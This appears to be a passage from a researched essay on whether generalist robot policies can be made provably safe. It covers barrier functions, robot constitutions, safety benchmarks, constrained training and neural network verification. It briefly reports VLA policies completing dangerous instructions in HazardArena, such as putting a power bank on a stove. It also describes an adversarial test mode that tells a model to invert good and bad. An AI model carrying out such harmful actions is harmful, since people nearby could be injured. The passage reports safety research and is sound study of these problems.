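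The machines have also become more complex. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a barrier function on a humanoid with 33 degrees of freedom while it balanced on one leg, performed tai chi and followed a remote operator's movements near obstacles. Feng and colleagues protected a model race car whose controller tended to drive too fast. The car completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, whereas it crashed three times on the first lap when unprotected.

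Finding the right property to enforce can take several tries, even for one robot with one task. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot has to jump across a 25 cm gap. When the robot was required only to avoid failure, it rarely completed the jump. When it also had to reach the far side, it often got there but could still fall on landing. It succeeded most often when it had to cross, land and remain safe afterwards, and this requirement also worked on the real robot.

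In all these cases, engineers knew beforehand which physical quantities mattered and what counted as failure. For example, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explicitly assumes that the controller receives the full state, and that the motion model and safety constraint are known and stay the same from training to deployment.

A generalist policy meets none of these assumptions. A barrier function restricts a command no matter what produced it, including a neural network, and engineers have built safety filters for VLAs on this principle. The immediate obstacle is that these filters lack the information the proof requires.

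### A camera image is not a state

Methods that learn barrier functions from data can work without explicit equations of motion, but *V-MORALS* (2026) points out that they still assume a state with few variables. The number of variables grows quickly for a home robot. A rigid object needs 12, six for its position and orientation and six for how these are changing. Ten objects and a seven-joint arm need 134. With only two grid points per variable, a reachability calculation would need about $10^{40}$ values.

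A robot can't always rely on a vision system to estimate all of this and then allow for its errors, as with the wall. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely, but camera images often don't. An opaque mug looks the same from the side whether it is empty or full of hot coffee, but it is dangerous to tilt only when full. A better camera would not help, because the mug hides the coffee.

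π0.7's images can also be up to three quarters of a second old. In that time, a robot approaching the wall at 0.8 m/s covers 0.6 m, which is more than its distance from the wall. An engineer who subtracted 0.6 m from that distance to allow for the lag would never let the robot move.

A large input is manageable if it contains the relevant information, as it did for the race car. The car's safety network took in more than 16,000 numbers, most of them from an image. The image was a top-down map of free and blocked cells, which the computer drew from a map of the track and the car's position. A motion-capture system measured that position because the car's own laser scanner was too unreliable at speed. Everything that mattered for avoiding the barriers was either in the image or among a few measurements of the car's motion.

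More tasks mean more variables. Cooking adds temperatures and the amount of liquid in each pan. Laundry adds cloth, and a single napkin modelled as a 20-by-20 mesh of moving points adds 2,400 variables. A proof covering all the tasks has to include all these variables, unless someone can also prove which ones are irrelevant to which task. The number of variables also changes from room to room, because the number of objects does.

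### Contact, cloth, liquids and people

The theorem for barrier functions requires $f$ and $g$ to vary without jumps, but when a gripper touches a cup, the forces on both change almost instantly. For walking robots, Ames and colleagues handle this with one set of equations for when a single foot is on the ground and a rule for the sudden change when the other foot lands. This works because footfalls come in a regular order, whereas on a crowded table almost anything can touch anything else. Twelve bodies form 66 pairs, and each pair may or may not be in contact, which gives about $7 \times 10^{19}$ combinations. Geometry rules out most of them, but every object a new task adds can touch all the others.

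Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly to tasks with a lot of contact, because it draws training examples from the entire state space. It also considers only the motors' most extreme commands, which suit swerving away from a barrier but not handling an object delicately.

Cloth and liquids are harder still, because small differences in stiffness, friction or fill level can change where they end up. Simulators can produce realistic folds and splashes, but a proof needs a limit on how far reality can differ from the simulation. An engineer can treat everything the model leaves out as a disturbance of limited size. As *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) notes, the guarantee then depends on specifying that limit properly.

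Givens and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong model in aircraft simulations by making the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the safety calculation assumed. The collision rate held steady until the change in speed roughly equalled the margin they had built in, then rose. A larger margin protected against larger errors, but it made the computed unsafe set match the true one less closely.

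An engineer can easily set a limit on how people move that almost certainly holds, but it leaves the robot very little freedom. Suppose any contact counts as unsafe and the opponent in the game is a person who can move at two metres a second. That person gains a metre each second on an arm retreating at one metre a second. If the calculation looks two seconds ahead, every state with someone within two metres of the arm is in the backward reachable tube, so the robot can never hand anybody a cup. The engineer could assume that people do not lunge at the arm, but then the guarantee depends on how they behave. Allowing gentle contact would also help, but the model would then have to predict the forces between the arm and a human body.

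A single limit for all tasks must be large enough for the worst of them. If the robot picks up toys around a running toddler, for example, its model of people has to include sudden dashes, and the same caution will slow it down when it loads the dishwasher for a seated adult. Separate limits would avoid this, but the robot would need a reliable way to tell which one applies, and the proof would depend on that too.

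### A new calculation for every set of rules

The functions $h$ and $g$ both encode an unsafe set chosen in advance. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) explains that changing this set usually means redesigning or retraining the protection. An unsafe set is also much harder to specify for a home than for a racetrack. According to *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), a person's safety may depend jointly on distance, force, temperature and what the robot is carrying, and some household hazards have no geometric description.

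Suppose, however, that engineers had a precise description of every hazard. They still could not solve each one separately and combine the answers. Imagine a robot that is moving too fast to stop. It can avoid a chair on its left by steering right, or a child on its right by steering left, but when both are there, it hits one of them. For two unsafe sets with values $V_1$ and $V_2$, the value for avoiding both satisfies

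$$V_{\text{both}} \le \min(V_1, V_2),$$

and it can be strictly lower. A state may therefore be safe under each rule separately but not under the two together, so every combination of rules needs its own calculation. If different tasks can switch 20 rules on or off, there are more than a million combinations.

### When the instruction changes

*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) defines a barrier function $h$ for a safe set "determined by a specific task". A rule to stay 0.1 m from the wall is sensible when a robot is driving past, but it prevents the robot from wiping the wall. Similarly, a bread knife has to touch the bread but must not touch a hand. A generalist robot would therefore need a different $h$ for each task and a way to choose the right one from the user's words. If the robot misunderstands the instruction, it can enforce the wrong $h$ without error.

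A change of task can also leave the robot outside the safe set, because a state that is safe for one task may be unsafe for the next. The theorem guarantees safety only for a robot that starts inside the set. Suppose an arm is sweeping crumbs off a table at full speed when its owner asks it to hand over the salt. The arm is already exceeding the speed limit for handovers. Ames and colleagues show that the controller can bring it back into the safe set, but this doesn't prevent the initial violation. With 200 instructions, an engineer would have to check 39,800 possible switches from one instruction to another.

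This would be much simpler if the robot always stopped in the same resting state between tasks. The engineer would then only need to prove that it can stop safely during each task and start each one safely from rest, which makes 400 checks. But stopping is not always safe. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* points out that abrupt braking may spill a hot drink and that a robot that freezes mid-movement may lose its balance. Each new task can add another situation in which stopping does harm.

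Even a complete safety proof would not guarantee that the robot finishes its task. When Ames and colleagues combine safety with progress towards a goal, they let the computer relax the goal whenever the two conflict. Reachability analysis can guarantee both by computing the states from which a robot can reach a target without entering the unsafe set, but each task then needs a target defined as precisely as its unsafe set. For "tidy the living room", someone would have to define every arrangement of objects that counts as tidy.

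## Can safe behaviour be written down, or taught, for every task?

A safety proof needs an exact definition of harm, but the same movement can be helpful in one place and dangerous in another. A robot that tilts a jug over a cup pours a drink, but the same tilt over a power socket may start a fire. The joint angles, speeds and forces are identical, so a rule about those quantities alone must allow both actions or forbid both.

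Somebody has to state in advance, precisely and for every case, what the robot must not do. Researchers call this the specification problem. Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum from physical to semantic, according to how much the judgement depends on context and how much time passes between the mistake and the harm. An arm hitting a shelf is at the physical end, because geometry is enough to detect the collision and the damage is immediate. Handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old is much nearer the semantic end, because the robot has to know that the child will probably eat it, and the harm comes only after the robot has handed it over without fault.

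Context and delay both make barrier functions and reachability calculations harder to apply. Safety can depend on facts that no sensor measures directly, such as whether the person at the table is allergic to peanuts. When harm is delayed, nothing is physically wrong at the moment of the mistake. A blanket on a space heater is not burning when the robot lets go of it, so an engineer must either model how cloth heats up or mark "blanket on heater" as unsafe, which requires thinking of that hazard beforehand. Past events can matter too. Lifting a jar by its lid is dangerous if someone loosened the lid earlier, even if it looks closed.

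Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such rules, and a rough count supports this. With 1,000 kinds of household object, there are 999,000 ways to put one kind on or in another. Ten yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether the stove is on or a child is present, raise the number of cases to about a billion. A general rule like "put nothing flammable on anything hot" covers many of these cases, but someone or something must still decide what counts as flammable and hot.

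### Rules in plain English

Roboticists said in 2009 that they could not program Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics because the laws are in English. Vision-language models have removed that obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a list of written rules, called a constitution, at the start of a model's prompt and ask the model whether a proposed action violates them.

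A model can also write the rules, starting with an ordinary photograph from a home or office. The model proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator draws it. The model then invents several situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones. One rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Another procedure merges thousands of these rules into a shorter list, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with those already on it.

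A language model finds exceptions to a rule by inventing a case in which the rule gives the wrong result. It then amends the rule to cover that case, and repeats. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids injuring a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

A benchmark called ASIMOV draws its questions from the same pictures, as well as from hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. A model has to decide whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with human raters. Sermanet and colleagues report a best score of 84.3%, averaged over two very different tests. In normal mode, the model simply answers. In adversary mode, the prompt tells it to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model they used.

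| Rules in the prompt | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same 128 rules after ten rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal mode, rules as long as a short novel improve agreement by only about four percentage points over no rules at all. The three words "Do no harm" reach 86.3%. Most of the judgement therefore comes from what the model already knows. The long constitution is much more useful when the model's own values are corrupted, because a specific rule, such as staying inside a fence, leaves less to interpretation. (The comparison with no rules is slightly unfair, since without a constitution the model has to answer a vaguer question.)

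The amendments also show how hard it is to finish a list of exceptions. Ten rounds of amendments made the 128 rules 24 times longer. The first round lowered agreement in normal mode from 85.6% to 80.6%, and ten rounds on Asimov's laws lowered it from 85.1% to 81.5%. The final version's answers still differ from people's on about one question in eight. That is far too high to treat the constitution as a finished specification, although it doesn't predict the error rate in a home, because the questions deliberately include difficult cases.

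In live tests, a model with a constitution objected to cutting a banana on the grounds that it was fragile, and to cutting an egg on the grounds that it was a living thing. One generated rule prohibited touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would make a home robot nearly useless. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no perfect constitution exists and that a model needs common sense to interpret any set of rules. They do not intend their own constitution for uses that require safety guarantees.

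A rule in English is not precise enough to serve as the specification for a proof. "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans" gives no speed or distance. Two models can interpret it differently, and an update can change how a single model interprets it. To prove that a robot obeys the rule, an engineer would first have to prove how the model will interpret it in every scene.

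### Exact rules and inexact eyes

Models often break safety rules even when the rules contain exact numbers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, which includes such rules. Under one of them, the robot can carry 10 kg per arm, must use two arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and cannot lift more. The model has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. The leading models of September 2025 broke rules of this kind in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Although the weight rule is clear, the model has to estimate each object's weight from a photograph.

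The same models did far better at recognising danger in a written description. The three strongest picked the most likely type of injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. The models were less accurate when judging actions. The top score was 74% for judging how a proposed action would change the risk, and 66% for judging how severe an injury could be after the action. With video in place of text, accuracy dropped by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40% for GPT-5.

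Videos also test whether a model can identify the last moment when a robot could still prevent an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of the videos. In the rest, a robot relying on its answer would have acted too late or earlier than necessary.

Newer models have improved on these results. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report significant gains in following physical safety rules and detecting people. Parada says Google's latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, also tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human when unsure. Training also helps. After Jindal and colleagues tuned a robotics model on just 200 examples of pictures with rules, it broke fewer rules than any of the leading models.

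Even a perfect score would have limited meaning, because the benchmark leaves out the most ambiguous scenarios. Five people rated each injury scenario, and Jindal and colleagues removed those on which the raters disagreed too much. This is sensible for a benchmark, since a question without an agreed answer can't be marked, but a robot in a home would still have to deal with ambiguous cases.

### Same movement, different meaning

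These tests all ask a model for an answer, but a VLA outputs arm movements. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowledge about hazards affects those movements. It used pairs of simulated scenes that require the same skill and differ only in what the objects mean. In one scene the instruction is to put a power bank on a tray, and in the other, to put it on a stove. A policy that fails to put the power bank on the stove may only lack the skill, so the safe scene checks whether it can do the movement. A policy that completes both tasks has failed to recognise the hazard.

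The collection contains 51 tasks in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, people and electricity. For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe versions from ten pairs of safe and unsafe tasks. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones, although training included no dangerous instructions. By the end of training, π0 succeeded in 36% of attempts at the safe tasks and 33% of attempts at the unsafe versions.

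The 33% understates the problem because it leaves out robots that started a harmful action but failed to complete it. Chen and colleagues therefore also record when a robot "commits", meaning that the gripper or the object reaches a position where harm is imminent. π0 committed in 61% of its attempts at the dangerous tasks. Policies can also rank differently on commitment than on success. When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, the policy NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed much more often (62% against 46%).

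The results were similar on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin standing in for the baby. π0 completed safe handovers in 89% of attempts and dangerous ones in 82%. Across five kinds of task, it completed 46.0% of the safe attempts and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

Chen and colleagues then added training examples in which the robot starts to follow a dangerous instruction but returns to its resting position before committing. Producing these examples takes little work because software generates them automatically. Adding them reduced dangerous completions on the real robot from 39.6% to 0.4%, while safe completions rose slightly, from 46.0% to 47.4%. The 0.4% is two dangerous completions in 500 attempts, so the true rate on those five tasks could be up to about 1.3%, at 95% confidence.

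It is less clear what the policy learned. The software builds the refusal examples from the same kinds of paired scene as the tests, so a low score may mean that the policy recognises only those hazards. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated where the safe and unsafe instructions looked most alike, as in handing something to a baby or serving food. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policy matches surface patterns. If a hazard resembles none of the examples, the policy could still treat it as an ordinary task.

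*Look Before You Jump In* (November 2026), a benchmark of household hazards, tested a version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained for safety. The policy never refused by staying still. In one group of tests, it did harm in 20.9% of episodes and failed without doing harm in the other 79.1%. A more skilful version might do more harm.

### A limit on average cost

Developers can also put safety into the training objective itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, give the policy a reward for progress on its task and, separately, a cost of 1 for each safety violation. Training then looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

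$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $b$ is the limit on expected cost, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. To solve this, the training procedure charges the policy a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. The price goes up while the average cost is above the limit and comes down when it is below. In the experiments, this adjustable price gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same limit.

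The policies learned in simulation, where breaking things does no real damage. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that reinforcement learning on a real robot is expensive and that unsafe experiments there have physical consequences. Zhang and colleagues used 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and deliberately included tight corners, fragile objects packed close together, knives balanced on edges and live stoves. They set the cost limit $b$ at 20% of the cost at which FLaRe, an earlier training method without a safety limit, settled.

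| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 83.58%, and success rates rose slightly. The policy also stayed fairly safe on unfamiliar goals and instructions where every policy failed, averaging a cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. These are strong results, but the policy still averages about eight violations each time it fetches something.

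Constrained training also has the specification problem, because somebody has to define the cost. Some violations are visible in a single step, such as touching a live stove. Others depend on a sequence of events, such as bumping into an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. Programmers write a test for each kind of violation, and anything they leave out adds nothing to the cost. Each violation also adds the same amount, whether the robot scrapes a wall or knocks a knife off a table.

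Training also has to include the hazards. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in simple one-room scenes without the deliberate hazards, its average cost on the object-finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9.

### One attempt, one home

The limit $b$ applies to the average cost, so it may not distinguish frequent minor harm from rare severe harm. Suppose each broken cup has a cost of 1 and scalding a person has a cost of 500. A robot that breaks a cup in half its attempts has an average cost of 0.5, and so does one that never breaks a cup but scalds someone once in a thousand attempts. If $b = 0.5$, both satisfy the constraint.

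An average does give a weak bound on single attempts. Because the total cost $C$ of an attempt is never negative,

$$\Pr[C \ge k] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k}.$$

The object-finding task had an average cost of 1.854, so at most 18.5% of attempts can have a cost of 10 or more. For a cost of 1 or more, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. To guarantee in this way that at most one attempt in 1,000 contains any violation, the average cost would have to be below 0.001, less than 1/1,800 of the measured value.

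The weighting by $\gamma$ makes this worse for delayed harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a violation at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start. If the robot puts a blanket on the heater and the violation is recorded only when the blanket catches fire many steps later, it has little effect on the training objective.

The average also covers many homes, so a robot can meet the limit and still be unsafe in some of them. If it causes no violations in 95 homes out of 100 and 40 per attempt in the other five, its average is 2, which is below the object-finding task's limit of about 2.3. The average also leaves out any home with a feature that the scene generator never produces.

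Zhang and colleagues' own tests show that the safety results can depend heavily on how the scenes look. They report that safety training eliminated attempts with a cost above 10 in the original scenes. When they changed only the colours, the average cost for finding and picking up an object rose to 15.3, so some attempts must have gone well above 10. For picking up an object, the average rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Changes in lighting and materials had much smaller effects. Outside simulation, they showed the policy avoiding obstacles on one pick-up task, with software first converting the camera images into object positions.

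*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to tighten the constraint, arguing that limits on expected cost leave some violations in place or make policies too cautious. Following Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, it trains a network to estimate from images whether the robot can still stay safe. Training rewards progress on the task when the robot can stay safe, and recovery when it is near an unsafe state. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA. But the network learns from safety scores assigned by a vision-language model, so it also learns that model's mistakes.

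*SafeDojo* (2026) trains on costs that a video model predicts for actions the robot has not yet taken. The policy can then practise without real accidents, but the limit applies to predicted rather than actual harm, so a hazard that the video model fails to predict adds nothing to the cost. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) leaves SafeVLA's trained policies unchanged and checks candidate actions before the robot carries them out, predicting whether each is safe and still allows the task to be finished. It also uses a stricter measure, closer to what a buyer wants to know, that counts an attempt as a safe success only if the robot finishes the task with no violations.

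Without an added check of this kind, constrained training cannot block an unsafe action after training ends. *VLSA* (2025) objects that SafeVLA's finished policy has no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary, so its safety depends on the network's outputs.

### Would enough common sense do?

People manage without a written specification. A babysitter, for example, gets a few instructions and works out the rest. By this argument, a model that understands homes as well as a sensible adult does needs no more rules than the babysitter. ASIMOV gives this view some support, since Gemini 1.5 Pro was nearly as good without a constitution as with one, and today's models are much stronger.

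One difficulty is getting a robot policy to act on what it knows about safety. Vision-language models recognise many of the hazards in HazardArena, but vision-language-action models built on such models still carried out the dangerous instructions. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on actions may suppress this knowledge or fail to connect it to movement. Sinha and colleagues warn more generally that a robot's reasoning and behaviour can disagree, as when it plans to pick up a bag of crisps gently and then crushes them.

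A developer could instead let a separate model judge each action before the robot carries it out. That model would have an error rate of its own. Suppose a home robot meets 100 truly dangerous situations a year and its judge recognises each with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

At 99.9% it is still almost 10%. Not every miss leads to an injury, and false alarms matter too. If the judge flags 1% of harmless actions, a robot that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day will stop unnecessarily about ten times a day, and its owner may well switch the judge off.

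Real errors are not independent. The judge that Chen and colleagues tested caught 77% of hazards on average across the seven categories, including every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the hazards to property. It would not protect a household whose robot tends to throw away jewellery, however often the robot consulted it. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough, and the maker has to measure misses and false alarms for each kind of hazard, using the robot's cameras in the homes where it will work. Better judgement cannot make up for missing information. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that serves spoiled milk because it has no sense of smell.

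Measuring errors also requires someone to decide the right answers. A maker could define harm as anything most people would object to, show recordings of the robot to a panel and count the objections. This would be precise enough for a statistical estimate but not for a proof, which needs a formula for what the panel would decide in scenes it has never seen. Where the panel splits, as it might over whether the robot should serve a guest a fourth whisky, the maker would have to pick an answer and tell the buyer what it is.

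## Can the policy network itself be verified?

Once a maker has chosen an exact rule, a policy network either obeys it on every input or it doesn't. The network is a long but fixed calculation, so in principle the question has a definite mathematical answer. Verification tools look for that answer by searching for a violation. For a network $N$, they ask whether

$$\exists x:\; P(x) \,\wedge\, Q(N(x)),$$

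where $P$ is true of the inputs that the guarantee should cover and $Q$ is true of the outputs that break the rule. If a tool proves that no such $x$ exists, the network obeys the rule on the whole set, including inputs that nobody has tested. If the tool finds one, engineers have a counterexample to study. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* distinguishes this from falsification, which only searches for counterexamples and proves nothing when it fails to find one.

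### A network with two neurons

Suppose a robot is driving down a corridor, and $x$ is its distance in metres to the right of the centre line, anywhere from −1 to 1. A tiny network sets the speed $y$, in metres per second, at which it moves back towards the centre:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The rule is that $y$ must never exceed 1.5. Testing a thousand values of $x$ would leave gaps between them, so a verifier passes the whole interval through the network at once, a method called bound propagation. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, each neuron is between 0 and 1, so $y$ is between 0 and 2. The rule is true, since $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and never exceeds 1, but an upper bound of 2 doesn't prove it. The bound is too high because the calculation allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require the robot to be on both sides of the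 corridor at once. Such overestimates are a known weakness of the approach, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

The verifier can now split the interval in two and check each half, a method known as branch and bound. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $h_2$ is zero and $y$ is at most 1. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, $h_1$ is zero and $y$ is again at most 1. The rule holds on both halves, so the proof is complete. If the limit had been 0.9, splitting could not have produced a proof, and the verifier would have found the counterexample $x = 1$.

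A tighter method bounds each neuron by a straight line instead of a number. Over this interval, $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds these bounds, $x$ cancels and $y \le 1$ follows without splitting. In larger networks, the lines fit less closely, so the verifier also has to split.

The number of splits makes verification difficult. Each neuron of this kind is either off or on, so two neurons have four combinations and 300 have about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Good bounds usually let a verifier discard most of these combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as the networks grow.

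### From thousands of parameters to billions

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on thousands of such queries in July. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 94% of the main-track queries with either a proof or a counterexample. The table shows its results on four sets of networks.

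| Networks | Parameters | Property to check | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Correct turn advice over ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label when one or more pixels change | 18 of 18 |
| Indoor object classifiers (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same label when the camera moves or turns very slightly | 99 of 100 |
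| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |

The last row matters most for robots, because VLAs are also transformers. Attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, yet the winning verifier left more than a third of the queries unsettled. π0.7 has five billion parameters, which makes it about 70,000 times larger. A verifier would also have to treat the random noise in the model's action network as another input and carry the bounds through that network five times, once for each refinement step.

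(Another tool, ACT, answered all 200 transformer queries with "safe". However, the designers of that benchmark had removed most cases with a known counterexample, so it would hardly expose a tool that wrongly declares networks safe. The judges penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.)

Results are similar for language models, which are built much like a VLA's backbone. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of a 124-million-parameter model, GPT-2. It covers tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word of one input. By their calibration, these changes go only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different word, so the verification does not cover any other sentence. The calculation also uses an error that they estimated from samples and doubled as a precaution, so it is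 not a strict proof.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that bounds often become too loose to be useful after passing through many layers. They propose verifying a model one block at a time and showing that every possible output of one block lies within the set of inputs already checked for the next. They have not yet achieved this for GPT-2, where the checked sets at one layer would need to be about five times larger.

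Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to back a "safe" answer with a proof that others can check.

Verification tools may improve quickly. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months by having Claude write the code, and it settled nearly as many queries as the winner. But even if a verifier could handle five billion parameters in a second, someone would still have to specify which inputs to check.

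### No formula for a kitchen

For the corridor robot, $P$ was "$x$ is between −1 and 1". If the rule is instead that an arm must stay still while a child's hand is on the table, $P$ has to be true of every camera image that shows a child's hand on a table, in any light and from any angle, and false of all other images. Nobody can write that formula, which would itself be a perfect hand detector that the robot could use directly.

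Researchers usually avoid the problem by verifying the network only on images that differ from a recorded image by at most a small amount at each pixel. This set is easy to define, but it contains almost none of the images a robot will see. In the MetaRoom queries, for example, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, so covering one metre of movement in one direction, in one unchanging room, would take some 50,000 queries. Even these small sets include many images that no camera position could produce, because they let each pixel vary independently within its range.

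Another difficulty with larger changes is that the property may be false. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites experiments in which deliberately chosen changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, too small for people to notice, cut the success rate of a VLA called OpenVLA from 95% to under 5%. A perfect verifier would return a counterexample in such a case, which would be useful to the developers but would not give the buyer a guarantee.

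At the other extreme, $P$ could cover every possible image. Almost all of them would be noise, and the verifier could not identify which ones contain a hand. A rule that applies to every image, such as a speed limit, is provable in principle, but a motor controller can enforce a speed limit without any proof about the network.

A generator network is a compromise between these extremes. In one group of competition queries, a network draws the road ahead of a car from the distance to the vehicle in front and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier joins this network to a second one that uses the picture to estimate the distance, then checks small ranges of the five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of these 21 queries. A similar approach worked for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway.

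The proof then covers only images that the generator can produce. This may be acceptable for a taxiway, which looks much the same along its length. A generator for kitchens would have to produce every kind of clutter, pet and reflection. Someone would also have to show that it leaves nothing out, which is the original problem again, but for the generator's range instead of the formula.

### One step is not a rollout

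Most of these queries also concern a single output, whereas a buyer cares about the whole attempt. Suppose a verifier proved that each of an arm's actions is accurate to within a millimetre. At 50 actions a second, the arm could still be half a metre off course after ten seconds if all the errors were in the same direction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* therefore calls for certificates that cover entire trajectories and combine limits on each step with a proof that errors do not build up.

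Temporal logic gives engineers a precise language for rules about whole attempts. It adds operators such as "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$) to ordinary logic, and the version for continuous quantities, signal temporal logic, can attach a time window to each. For the table-clearing robot, a specification might be

$$\Box_{[0,600]}\,(d \ge 0.1) \;\wedge\; \Diamond_{[0,600]}\,(n \ge 8),$$

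where $d$ is the distance in metres from the arm to the nearest person and $n$ is the number of dishes in the sink. In words, the arm keeps its distance throughout the next ten minutes, and at some point all eight dishes are in the sink. The logic also gives each attempt a score for how comfortably it met the specification.

A classic way to prove such a formula is model checking, which explores every possible execution of a system and looks for one that violates the formula. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* explains that this requires a model listing the system's states, the actions available in each and the states they can lead to. The policy network supplies only the choice of action, so somebody still has to describe how the world changes afterwards, including what the next camera image will look like.

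When that description is small, verifiers can prove properties of the whole loop. One set of competition queries combines a controller, the equations of motion and a learned safety function into a single network. The verifier checks for every state that the function respects the safety limits and that the system cannot leave the safe set. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 queries. These systems have two to six state variables, and the combined networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, whereas control engineers have no model of a kitchen that is this compact.

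### Verifying only the part that chooses the action

If a network is too large to verify and its images are too varied to describe, a developer can try to ensure safety without doing either. One option is to check each action the network proposes, as *LEAP* (2026) does against constraints written in the proof language Lean. Another is to divide the policy in two and verify the smaller part, as Davide Corsi, Kyungmin Kim and Roy Fox do with FEARL in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (June 2026).

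The larger part, the controller, can be a VLA. It condenses the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers, the context vector $z$. A final function keeps each number between −1 and 1. The smaller part, the safety module, takes $z$ and readings $s$ from separate safety sensors, such as laser distances or the robot's position, and outputs the action. It has two layers of 32 units. With 11 distance readings and 16 context numbers, it has about 2,000 parameters, compared with roughly 256 million in the controller's backbone.

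Every rule has the same form. If the sensor readings lie in a certain region $\mathcal{R}$, the module must not choose certain actions, whatever the context vector:

$$s \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{action} \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every } z \in [-1,1]^{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of context values. For the indoor robot, one rule is that if the three leftmost laser readings are all below 0.2 m, it must not turn left or drive forward.

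This avoids the need for a formula for camera images. The controller may mistake a chair for a shadow or misunderstand the instruction, but the result is still a list of numbers between −1 and 1, and the verifier has to consider every such list. The rules refer only to distances and positions, which engineers can write down exactly.

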